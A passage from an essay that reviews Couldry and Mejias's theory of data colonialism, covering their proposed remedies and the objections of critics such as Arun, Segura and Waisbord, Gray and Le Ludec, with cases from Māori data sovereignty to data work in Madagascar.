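Couldry and Mejias explain the weakness of these remedies through Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who supported the Nazis and approved of European conquest. They use him because he was frank about how conquest worked. In *The Nomos of the Earth* (1950), Schmitt argued that Europeans seized the land in the Americas, destroyed the existing order and based a new legal order on the conquest. He did not claim that this was lawful by the rules of its time. The Europeans' legal claim to the land was "effective occupation", which he justified by their supposedly superior reason. In his view, making a scientific map of land unknown to Europeans gave a better claim to it than living there.

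Couldry and Mejias see the same sequence in the data economy. Companies first gathered the data, then justified keeping it by pointing to what only their computers could learn from it. In January 2019, a day after it was fined for privacy violations, Google announced that data was "more like sunlight than oil", which implies that nobody owns it. Couldry and Mejias conclude that companies have no more right to the data they hold than colonial states had to the territory they occupied. In their view, a law that regulates how data is used but accepts companies' right to hold it concedes the main point.

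This argument is persuasive as a warning about how companies come to feel entitled to the data they possess, but it is incomplete as a guide for legislators because it does not settle what should happen to data that companies already hold. Companies could delete it, return it or hand it to a public body, and each choice would have very different effects.

### What they propose instead

Couldry and Mejias begin the last chapter of *The Costs of Connection* by asking people to reject the claim that total data collection is rational or inevitable. They draw on Quijano, who argued that other cultures also sought knowledge of society as a whole but accepted that its parts would differ. Anyone can reject the claim, but it matters most when people with some authority do so. A school board, for instance, could ask a software company to show why it must record every pupil's mistakes.

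They also adopt "seamfulness", a concept from the sociologist Janet Vertesi. Technology companies like their products to be seamless, so that data passes between them unnoticed. Seamfulness means "insisting on boundaries to the continuous flow of data", as Obia quotes from the book. Engineers would have to build these boundaries and regulators would have to enforce them. A smart fridge might alert its owner that the milk is running out but be unable to send that information to a supermarket or an insurer. This is one of the more practical ideas in the chapter, but it is very close to Cohen's principle of semantic discontinuity. It restricts where data goes, but the fridge still collects it, so if that weakness is fatal to Cohen's principle, it is fatal to seamfulness too.

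Mejias contributes the idea of the "paranodal", the space that looks empty around the nodes (such as people or devices) and links in a diagram of a network. He wants people to use this space to escape surveillance and imagine other ways of living together. Tenants might organize in a church hall, for example, instead of on Facebook. This suits people who can choose where to meet, but a driver who gets her work through an app cannot leave the network without losing her income. Couldry and Mejias themselves accept that the world's connectedness is irreversible.

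Couldry and Mejias propose common research to produce public knowledge of a kind that companies now keep to themselves. Academics would share research tools with the people whom data collection affects, and those people would help choose the questions and work out solutions. For instance, drivers could pool their pay records to find out how an app sets their wages. However, outsiders would still lack most of the companies' data.

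In his October 2019 article, Mejias describes three approaches to decolonizing data, which overlap with the book.

- **Question the universal story.** People should stop accepting that data extraction is progress for everyone, or that only corporations are able to make use of data.
- **Reclaim space and time.** Users may leave some platforms, but Mejias mainly hopes that the labour, environmental, peace and social justice movements will take up the issue together.
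- **Learn from other decolonization struggles.** Colonized peoples resisted with their own culture and also with the colonizer's language and technology. Mejias thinks that more privileged people can learn from them without claiming to be equally oppressed.

Couldry and Mejias don't expect individuals to achieve much by quitting platforms on their own. At the Harvard talk, Sasha Costanza-Chock, a scholar of social movements then at MIT, objected that deleting Facebook is still a small act of resistance. Couldry and Mejias agreed that it can be worthwhile but said that people need to share the burden. A parent who has organized children's parties on Facebook for ten years can leave much more easily if the other parents help.

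### Is this enough?

Obia admires the book's diagnosis but thinks the remedies are too small for the problem. He would use regulation to dismantle the business model, so that platforms could no longer make money by extracting data. He admits that this would be costly and would transform the global economy.

His proposal fits the book's premises better than seamfulness does. If collecting the data is wrong in itself, the obvious remedy is to forbid it. Couldry and Mejias do not propose a general ban, although in their 2019 article they say that legal reform must play some part and call for a challenge to the "direction and rationale of capitalism as a whole". Couldry came closer at the Harvard talk when he discussed the World Wide Web Foundation's proposed contract for the web. He said it lacked "moral sharpness" and that some practices should simply stop, whatever their benefits, such as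 the constant tracking of Amazon's warehouse workers and the implants that marketers hope to put in people's bodies. These bans would cover much less of the economy than Obia's, but a parliament could draft them now.

Any such plan also has to deal with the laws that help companies extract data. In *'Data Colonialism' and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, a review of *Data Grab*, the Yale legal scholar Arun (2025) finds Mejias and Couldry too optimistic about law, which they mostly present as a restraint on companies. Arun points to California's Proposition 22, which lets Uber and Lyft classify drivers as independent contractors and so avoid giving them employee protections. Contract and trade secret law give companies exclusive control of the data they gather. The companies also lobby lawmakers and international bodies such as the World Trade Organization, so she doubts that local campaigns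 can succeed unless they join forces across borders.

The criticism is fair of *Data Grab* but less fair of Couldry and Mejias's earlier work. In 2019 they had already drawn on Cohen, whom Arun also cites, to argue that legal reasoning treats data as ownerless and so helps to justify taking it. Their reading of Schmitt rests on the same idea. Arun adds a list of particular laws. Campaigners can try to repeal a ballot measure or narrow trade secret protection, which is easier than changing a whole way of thinking.

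### From principles to a playbook

Couldry and Mejias became more practical after 2019. In June 2020 they founded Tierra Común, a network of academics and activists, with the Mexican scholar Paola Ricaurte. The network's handbook, *Resisting Data Colonialism* (Acevedo, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023), collects nine stories of resistance, including a campaign against surveillance in Recife, Brazil, and a search for community alternatives to automated licence plate readers in the American Midwest. Others concern a mine in Chiapas and a planned Google data centre in Chile. The stories show people resisting, which the last chapter of the 2019 book mostly does not, but the fight over the mine is not about data in the book's sense.

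*Data Grab* ends with what Mejias and Couldry call a playbook, made up of three "plays". The first is to work within the system, using its own institutions, such as courts and data protection law. The second is to work against it, through actions such as protest, and the third is to work beyond it by building alternatives. They object to the use of data purely for profit "without social validation and public control", not to data as such. Governments and communities could apply this standard more easily than the minimal integrity of the self.

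Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, is the best example of working beyond the system. It gathered recordings from Māori speakers and used them to build its own speech recognition tools. It shares the data only under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, which keeps control with Māori. Arun describes the project as the book's hopeful ending, in which Māori people record their language on their own terms instead of letting companies define their culture.

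The case shows that a community can use the same techniques as a technology company without giving up control of its data. But Māori have a common language, existing institutions and a strong reason to protect what they collect. Few groups of app users share these advantages, and strangers who use the same hydration app have none of them.

Māori technologists were still pursuing the idea in 2026. In August, *Māori-Led AI* (Tukaki, 2026) reported on a new partnership that aims to make *tikanga*, Māori custom, central to AI. In November, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) described a workshop by the technologist Amber Craig on resisting "the colonial grab on our data". Craig treats information as a living treasure that people look after but do not own. Paying people for their data, by contrast, assumes that data is property with a price to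 be negotiated.

In a February 2025 article excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center, Couldry and Mejias write that Elon Musk's alliance with President Trump might seem shocking but "makes absolute sense within colonial history". They call for grassroots resistance in the United States to Musk's cost-cutting office. Their choice is understandable, because data protection law depends on a government willing to enforce it, and the administration was helping to take the data. However, courts, state governments and Congress could still restrain the administration, so working within the system remained possible.

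## Reviews, critics and the authors' replies

Reviewers of *The Costs of Connection* mostly admired its historical range. Stine Lomborg praised the way Couldry and Mejias connect Marx, Foucault and decolonial theory with current work on data justice. Wendy M. Grossman, writing for ZDNet, said they placed the internet in a much broader history than other commentators had attempted. The book's publisher quotes both of these comments, and because publishers choose favorable lines, they are a poor guide to either reviewer's overall opinion. Obia called the book's diagnosis "near-faultless" and liked that it covers rich countries too, since other scholars tend to look only at the Global South (roughly, the poorer and mostly formerly colonized countries).

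Laura Carter, a human rights researcher, was more critical in *Book Review* (Carter, 2019). She thought the book was at its best on resistance, because it shows that the data industry depends on ideas as well as technology. One such idea is that only technology companies have the skill to use data, and people can dispute that without building a rival platform. But she wanted Couldry and Mejias to acknowledge more fully that data colonialism, unlike the historical kind, does not depend on violence. She also thought that their picture of a self with no space left to call its own "perhaps owes more to the hype" of the industry than they admit. When officials use data points to decide who gets welfare benefits, Carter argued, a claimant keeps her autonomy but has fewer chances to use it. This harm is easier to check than the loss of self that Couldry and Mejias describe, because researchers can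 count refused benefits.

### Colonialism without conquest

Carter's point about violence is a common objection to the theory. María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord, who study media movements in Latin America, raised it in *Between Data Capitalism and Data Citizenship* (2019), months before *The Costs of Connection* appeared. They were responding to a journal article in which Couldry and Mejias set out the same thesis. They wrote that colonialism is "unthinkable without violence", meaning the seizure of lands and peoples by physical force. They argued that data companies use devious methods but have no standing armies or slavery behind them.

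Segura and Waisbord also thought that the comparison between terms of service and the *Requerimiento* went too far. Native peoples who rejected the Spanish demand faced war and enslavement, while someone who rejects Google's terms can install another browser. They prefer the terms "data extractivism", "data exploitation" or "dataveillance".

The term "data extractivism" has a closer link to colonial history than one might expect. Clément Le Ludec, who studies data workers, discusses it in "Critiques of Data Colonialism", a chapter of *Dialogues in Data Power* (2024). He points out that scholars already use "extractivism" for industries such as mining and textiles, where companies from richer countries take value out of poorer ones, often through relationships that date from colonial rule.

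Another way around the objection is to treat colonialism as a metaphor. Thatcher, O'Sullivan and Mahmoudi used the term before Couldry and Mejias did, in a 2016 article called *Data colonialism through accumulation by dispossession*, subtitled "New metaphors for daily data". Thatcher and colleagues argued that companies capture data on such unequal terms that this amounts to Harvey's accumulation by dispossession, and that utopian talk of a digital frontier hides this. Pointing out that Facebook has no army doesn't refute a metaphor. But a metaphor can't support a forecast, and Couldry and Mejias want to draw conclusions about the next stage of capitalism from the colonial past.

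In their 2021 article, Couldry and Mejias accept that physical violence is a real difference between historical colonialism and data colonialism. They argue that data colonialism needs less force to establish itself because it builds on more than two centuries of capitalist social relations. They add that historical colonizers also came to rely on other methods, including law and supposedly scientific data collection. In their view, the absence of physical violence today "merely confirms the multiplicity of means" by which dispossession can happen.

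This reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks colonialism consisted only of massacres. But colonial courts and land surveys mostly came after conquest and depended on it. A magistrate could take a village's land with a document because soldiers had already made resistance hopeless. To show that colonialism can happen without conquest, Couldry and Mejias would need cases in which the legal methods came first and worked without any threat of force. Some rulers did sign away territory by treaty, but often under the threat of naval attack.

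The reply also makes the definition of colonialism rather easy to meet. Couldry and Mejias now see the core of colonialism as a "consistent vision of the world's resources" that allows a few people to claim them, together with appropriation on a vast scale. The requirement of scale excludes some cases, such as a local monopoly. But the owners of industrial fishing fleets also take a resource from all over the world, keep most of the gain and defend the practice as efficient, and most people would call the result overfishing, not colonialism. Without conquest or foreign rule in the definition, it is hard to say what separates colonialism from any very large industry whose owners confidently defend it.

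Couldry and Mejias have since adjusted their wording. According to Arun, they explain in *Data Grab* that they do not intend a "literal comparison" with historical colonialism and are describing a new colonialism that runs alongside it. This is compatible with the first book, since a new form of colonialism need not look much like the older ones. But their argument now depends more on how they define colonialism, because they can no longer rely on resemblance.

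In her afterword to the Slovenian edition, Neja Berger distinguishes two meanings of data colonialism. In the book's sense, it results from extracting data from Western users of platforms. In a more literal sense, it is the use of current technology to watch and kill colonized people. She writes that the Orwellian surveillance some Western critics fear for themselves is already a reality for those people. In October 2025 she moderated a public discussion of the book in Ljubljana. In Maska's *Discussion at the launch of the book The Costs of Connection* (2025), the organizers asked whether it makes sense to speak of a new phase of capitalism at all.

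Irene Fubara-Manuel, in *Dialogues in Data Power*, traces the history of Berger's second meaning. In British-ruled Bengal, William Herschel took the handprint of a road contractor, Rajyadhar Kōnāi, in place of a signature on a deed. He sent the print to Francis Galton, who later established the science of fingerprinting. Today, racialized citizens of former colonies have to provide more data than other travellers at the British border. Until 2020, the Home Office also used an algorithm that sorted visa applicants partly by "suspect nationalities". Fubara-Manuel notes that colonial data collection of this kind involves no terms of service and no pretence of consent.

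Couldry and Mejias's definition fits these cases badly, because it requires that somebody extract data for profit, and a border agency mainly wants control. They could answer that companies profit from building such systems, and they do include Palantir and Axon in the social quantification sector. But the theory would then cover the most plainly colonial uses of data only because contractors profit from them, which is odd for a theory that takes the word "colonialism" literally.

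### One theory for every country

In *Big Data from the South(s)* (2019), Stefania Milan and Emiliano Treré called on researchers to "de-Westernize" the study of datafication, the process of turning activities and relationships into data that computers can process. They warned against what they called "data universalism", the habit of treating datafication as if it stood outside history and local circumstances. They endorsed the idea of data colonialism, and their special issue of *Television & New Media* included the article by Couldry and Mejias, but other scholars read the warning as a criticism of the theory.

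Calzati argues that Couldry and Mejias essentialize the self, "colonialism" and the social quantification sector. He thinks they detach the last two from their historical and material roots. He prefers to see datafication as the product of a complex network of technologies and institutions, and he recommends ethnography, the close observation of how particular people live with data.

Couldry and Mejias reply that a general theory can describe a drive by business and government to turn life into data everywhere without assuming that this drive works the same way everywhere. They reject that assumption, and they find it "curious" that Calzati treats general statements as a colonizing move. Their argument is stronger than his, since a doctor can say that a virus has spread around the world without claiming that it is equally deadly in every country.

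The distinction is harder to apply to China, which Calzati singles out as needing a different context. In the same 2021 article, Couldry and Mejias contrast the "profit-motivated" model of Silicon Valley with the "control-motivated" model of the Chinese Communist Party. If the party's motive is control, much of what it gathers is not data in the book's sense. Alibaba and Tencent make money from data much as American platforms do, so the theory covers much of what happens in China, but it explains less about the state, which is what makes the country different.

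Other scholars have proposed narrower theories. Couldry and Mejias compare their own with two of them.

| Term | Main setting | Link between data and colonialism |
|---|---|---|
| Digital colonialism (Michael Kwet) | US technology companies in the Global South, especially southern Africa | Companies continue an older economic imperialism and benefit from its legacy |
| Technocolonialism (Mirca Madianou) | Humanitarian work, such as aid to refugees | Data practices take a distinctive form where colonial rule and later policies have shaped social and economic power |
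| Data colonialism (Couldry and Mejias) | Potentially anywhere | Taking data for profit is itself a new form of colonial appropriation |

Couldry and Mejias object that Kwet says little about Chinese companies in Africa, and that one could redescribe his account as surveillance capitalism in a formerly colonized setting. They also ask whether technocolonialism covers poor people in rich countries, since organizations extract data from them in similar ways. If it does, its special connection with the Global South becomes less clear. These are fair questions, but technocolonialism is a theory of humanitarian aid, so leaving out American welfare offices doesn't make it wrong.

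Facebook's Free Basics scheme offers phone users free access to a limited set of online services. Couldry and Mejias cite the media scholar Toussaint Nothias's 2020 study of the scheme in Africa to support two points. The first is that a colonial legacy still shapes how capitalism develops, which is close to Kwet's position. The second is that technology companies are building the connections that will make wide-ranging data extraction possible, which is closer to their own. Both may be true, but neither a colonial past nor Facebook's global ambition alone determined where the scheme went ahead, since India's telecoms regulator blocked Free Basics in 2016 while the scheme spread in much of Africa.

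Free Basics is also relevant to another objection from Segura and Waisbord, who argue that capitalists do not want everyone's data equally. In 2015, only 54.4% of Latin Americans used the internet and 43.4% of households had a connection. They reason that a drive to extract data from everyone would have connected the rest. They add that Latin American states never built the large information systems that prepared the way for data capitalism in the North.

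Couldry and Mejias accept that data colonialism may spread unevenly. They answer that China achieved intense datafication in less than half a century, and that US companies are offering their machine-learning expertise to help redesign Latin American welfare systems. Free Basics supports their reply, since Facebook aimed it at people with little or no internet access. Segura and Waisbord's figures are also more than ten years old, and access has grown since. Still, companies began with well-off users, whom advertisers value most, whereas colonizers rarely began with the middle class at home.

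The best evidence for a narrower theory comes from Madagascar. Le Ludec and his colleagues interviewed 147 workers, managers and directors at ten Malagasy companies and surveyed 296 data workers. Most workers earned between 96 and 126 euros a month, and team leaders eight to ten times as much. Firms in the industry benefit from tax-free zones that Madagascar created for textiles in 1989. Of the 48 companies that offer digital services there, French entrepreneurs own 26 and Malagasy citizens own nine. Most workers speak fluent French, which they learned at school, online or in language classes. Le Ludec counts this fluency among the "colonial skills" that the export industry needs.

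Le Ludec doubts that one concept can cover both Malagasy data workers and people who post pictures on Instagram. The workers process data to survive, while many Instagram users have the security of living in a rich country. In the book's own terms, the workers' main tie to the AI industry is a labour relation, because companies pay them for their time. Couldry and Mejias keep labour relations in their theory, and Arun credits *Data Grab* with discussing the colonial origins of platform work. The theory can therefore include these workers, but its most original concept, the data relation, explains little about their situation.

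A focus on the Global South can also produce stereotypes. Segura and Waisbord warn against assuming that activists there always reject Western ideas. Latin American campaigners draw on international law and political traditions from Europe and the United States. They also took part in the process that led to Brazil's Marco Civil of 2014, a law protecting civil rights online. In *Beyond extraction*, Horst, Sargent and Gaspard object to accounts that treat the South only as a source of data and cheap labour, and they describe organizations there that handle data for their own purposes.

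*Critical data studies with Latin America* (2024) draws on the region's older social thought, including dependency theory, which attributes a country's poverty to its subordinate place in the world economy. Scholars can use that tradition to discuss overexploitation and national control of data without starting from data colonialism.

### Is extraction the main harm?

Following Quijano, Couldry and Mejias trace the promises of Big Data back to Europe's claim that its worldview was universal reason. Yet they describe the central point of the decolonial approach as "the self-rationalizing appropriation of resources on a vast global scale". In that description, the claim to superior knowledge is a justification for the appropriation, whereas Quijano considered that claim fundamental.

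The difference affects the remedy. A government that recovered its citizens' data from foreign companies would have put much of the wrong right if the main wrong is the taking, but would merely have replaced the companies if it is the claim to know everyone from above. Couldry and Mejias lean towards the second view when they warn that nationalist "technological sovereignty", as in Russia and Iran, can be as much of a threat as data colonialism. This suggests that extraction matters less to their position than their definition implies. They also published a separate reply, *Response on 'The decolonial turn in data and technology research'* (2021).

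Catriona Gray argues in *Between Knowledge and Value* (2023) that colonialism was "far more than a single dynamic of appropriation". She points out that colonies also allowed capitalist social relations to expand and gave governments a place to test methods of rule. She says such testing continues in humanitarian settings, where organizations try out biometric identification. In a longer article, *More than Extraction* (2023), she calls comparisons with natural resources "inapt" and wants researchers to study present-day colonial relations instead of relying on historical analogy.

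Gray prefers the concept of dispossession. She borrows the political theorist Robert Nichols's idea that dispossession can turn a thing into property in the course of taking it. His idea suits data well, because nobody owned a record of a person's movements before a company made one. Couldry and Mejias could accept most of this, since they insist that companies have to configure life before they can extract data from it.

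Gray and Couldry and Mejias differ more over who suffers. Gray stresses that data collection exposes racialized people to more surveillance and gives them less protection. In 2023 she noted that the European Union's draft AI Act left out systems aimed at people on the move. Couldry and Mejias also regard racial inequality as inherent in these practices, and they expect data extraction to add new divisions to inherited ones. But Gray starts with those differences, whereas their theory starts with the appropriation of "human life" and has to add them afterwards.

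Arun argues that the harm lies in how datasets classify people. In *Data Grab*, Mejias and Couldry acknowledge that classification can disadvantage people, but they attribute this to AI and its algorithms. Arun replies that the damage begins earlier, when somebody chooses the categories for recording people. She thinks this is more like rebuilding a seafaring town without piers than stealing a community's oil. Her comparison solves a problem for the theory, because a person can keep everything that a company records about her and still be harmed by the record. For example, a visa applicant keeps her nationality when an official enters it in a database, but she may be refused the visa because of that entry.

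Benedetta Brevini, in *Dialogues in Data Power*, thinks the theory neglects the environment. Data technologies need minerals, energy and water, and many mines in the Global South are on indigenous land, where mining can displace communities without their consent. She cites a projection that lithium demand in the European Union will rise by 3,500% by 2050 and links it to AI, though most lithium goes into batteries, especially for electric cars. Her general point is sound, because mining of this kind is colonial appropriation in its older sense and is hard to explain with a theory in which data takes the place of land. In 2021 Couldry and Mejias did include harm to the physical environment among the effects of extractive technologies, but it plays no part in their definition.

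Andrea Jimenez, who responds to the other contributors in the same chapter, finds data colonialism too vague to use in her research. She worked on a water observatory in Lima, where the supply of water and the data about it have favoured richer residents since colonial times. Official datasets left out marginalized people. She and her colleagues chose "data justice" instead, because debating what exactly was colonial would have distracted them from correcting the injustice. They built a platform on which people missing from the official data could choose to be included. These residents had suffered because nobody had collected data about them, a harm that a theory of extraction explains poorly.
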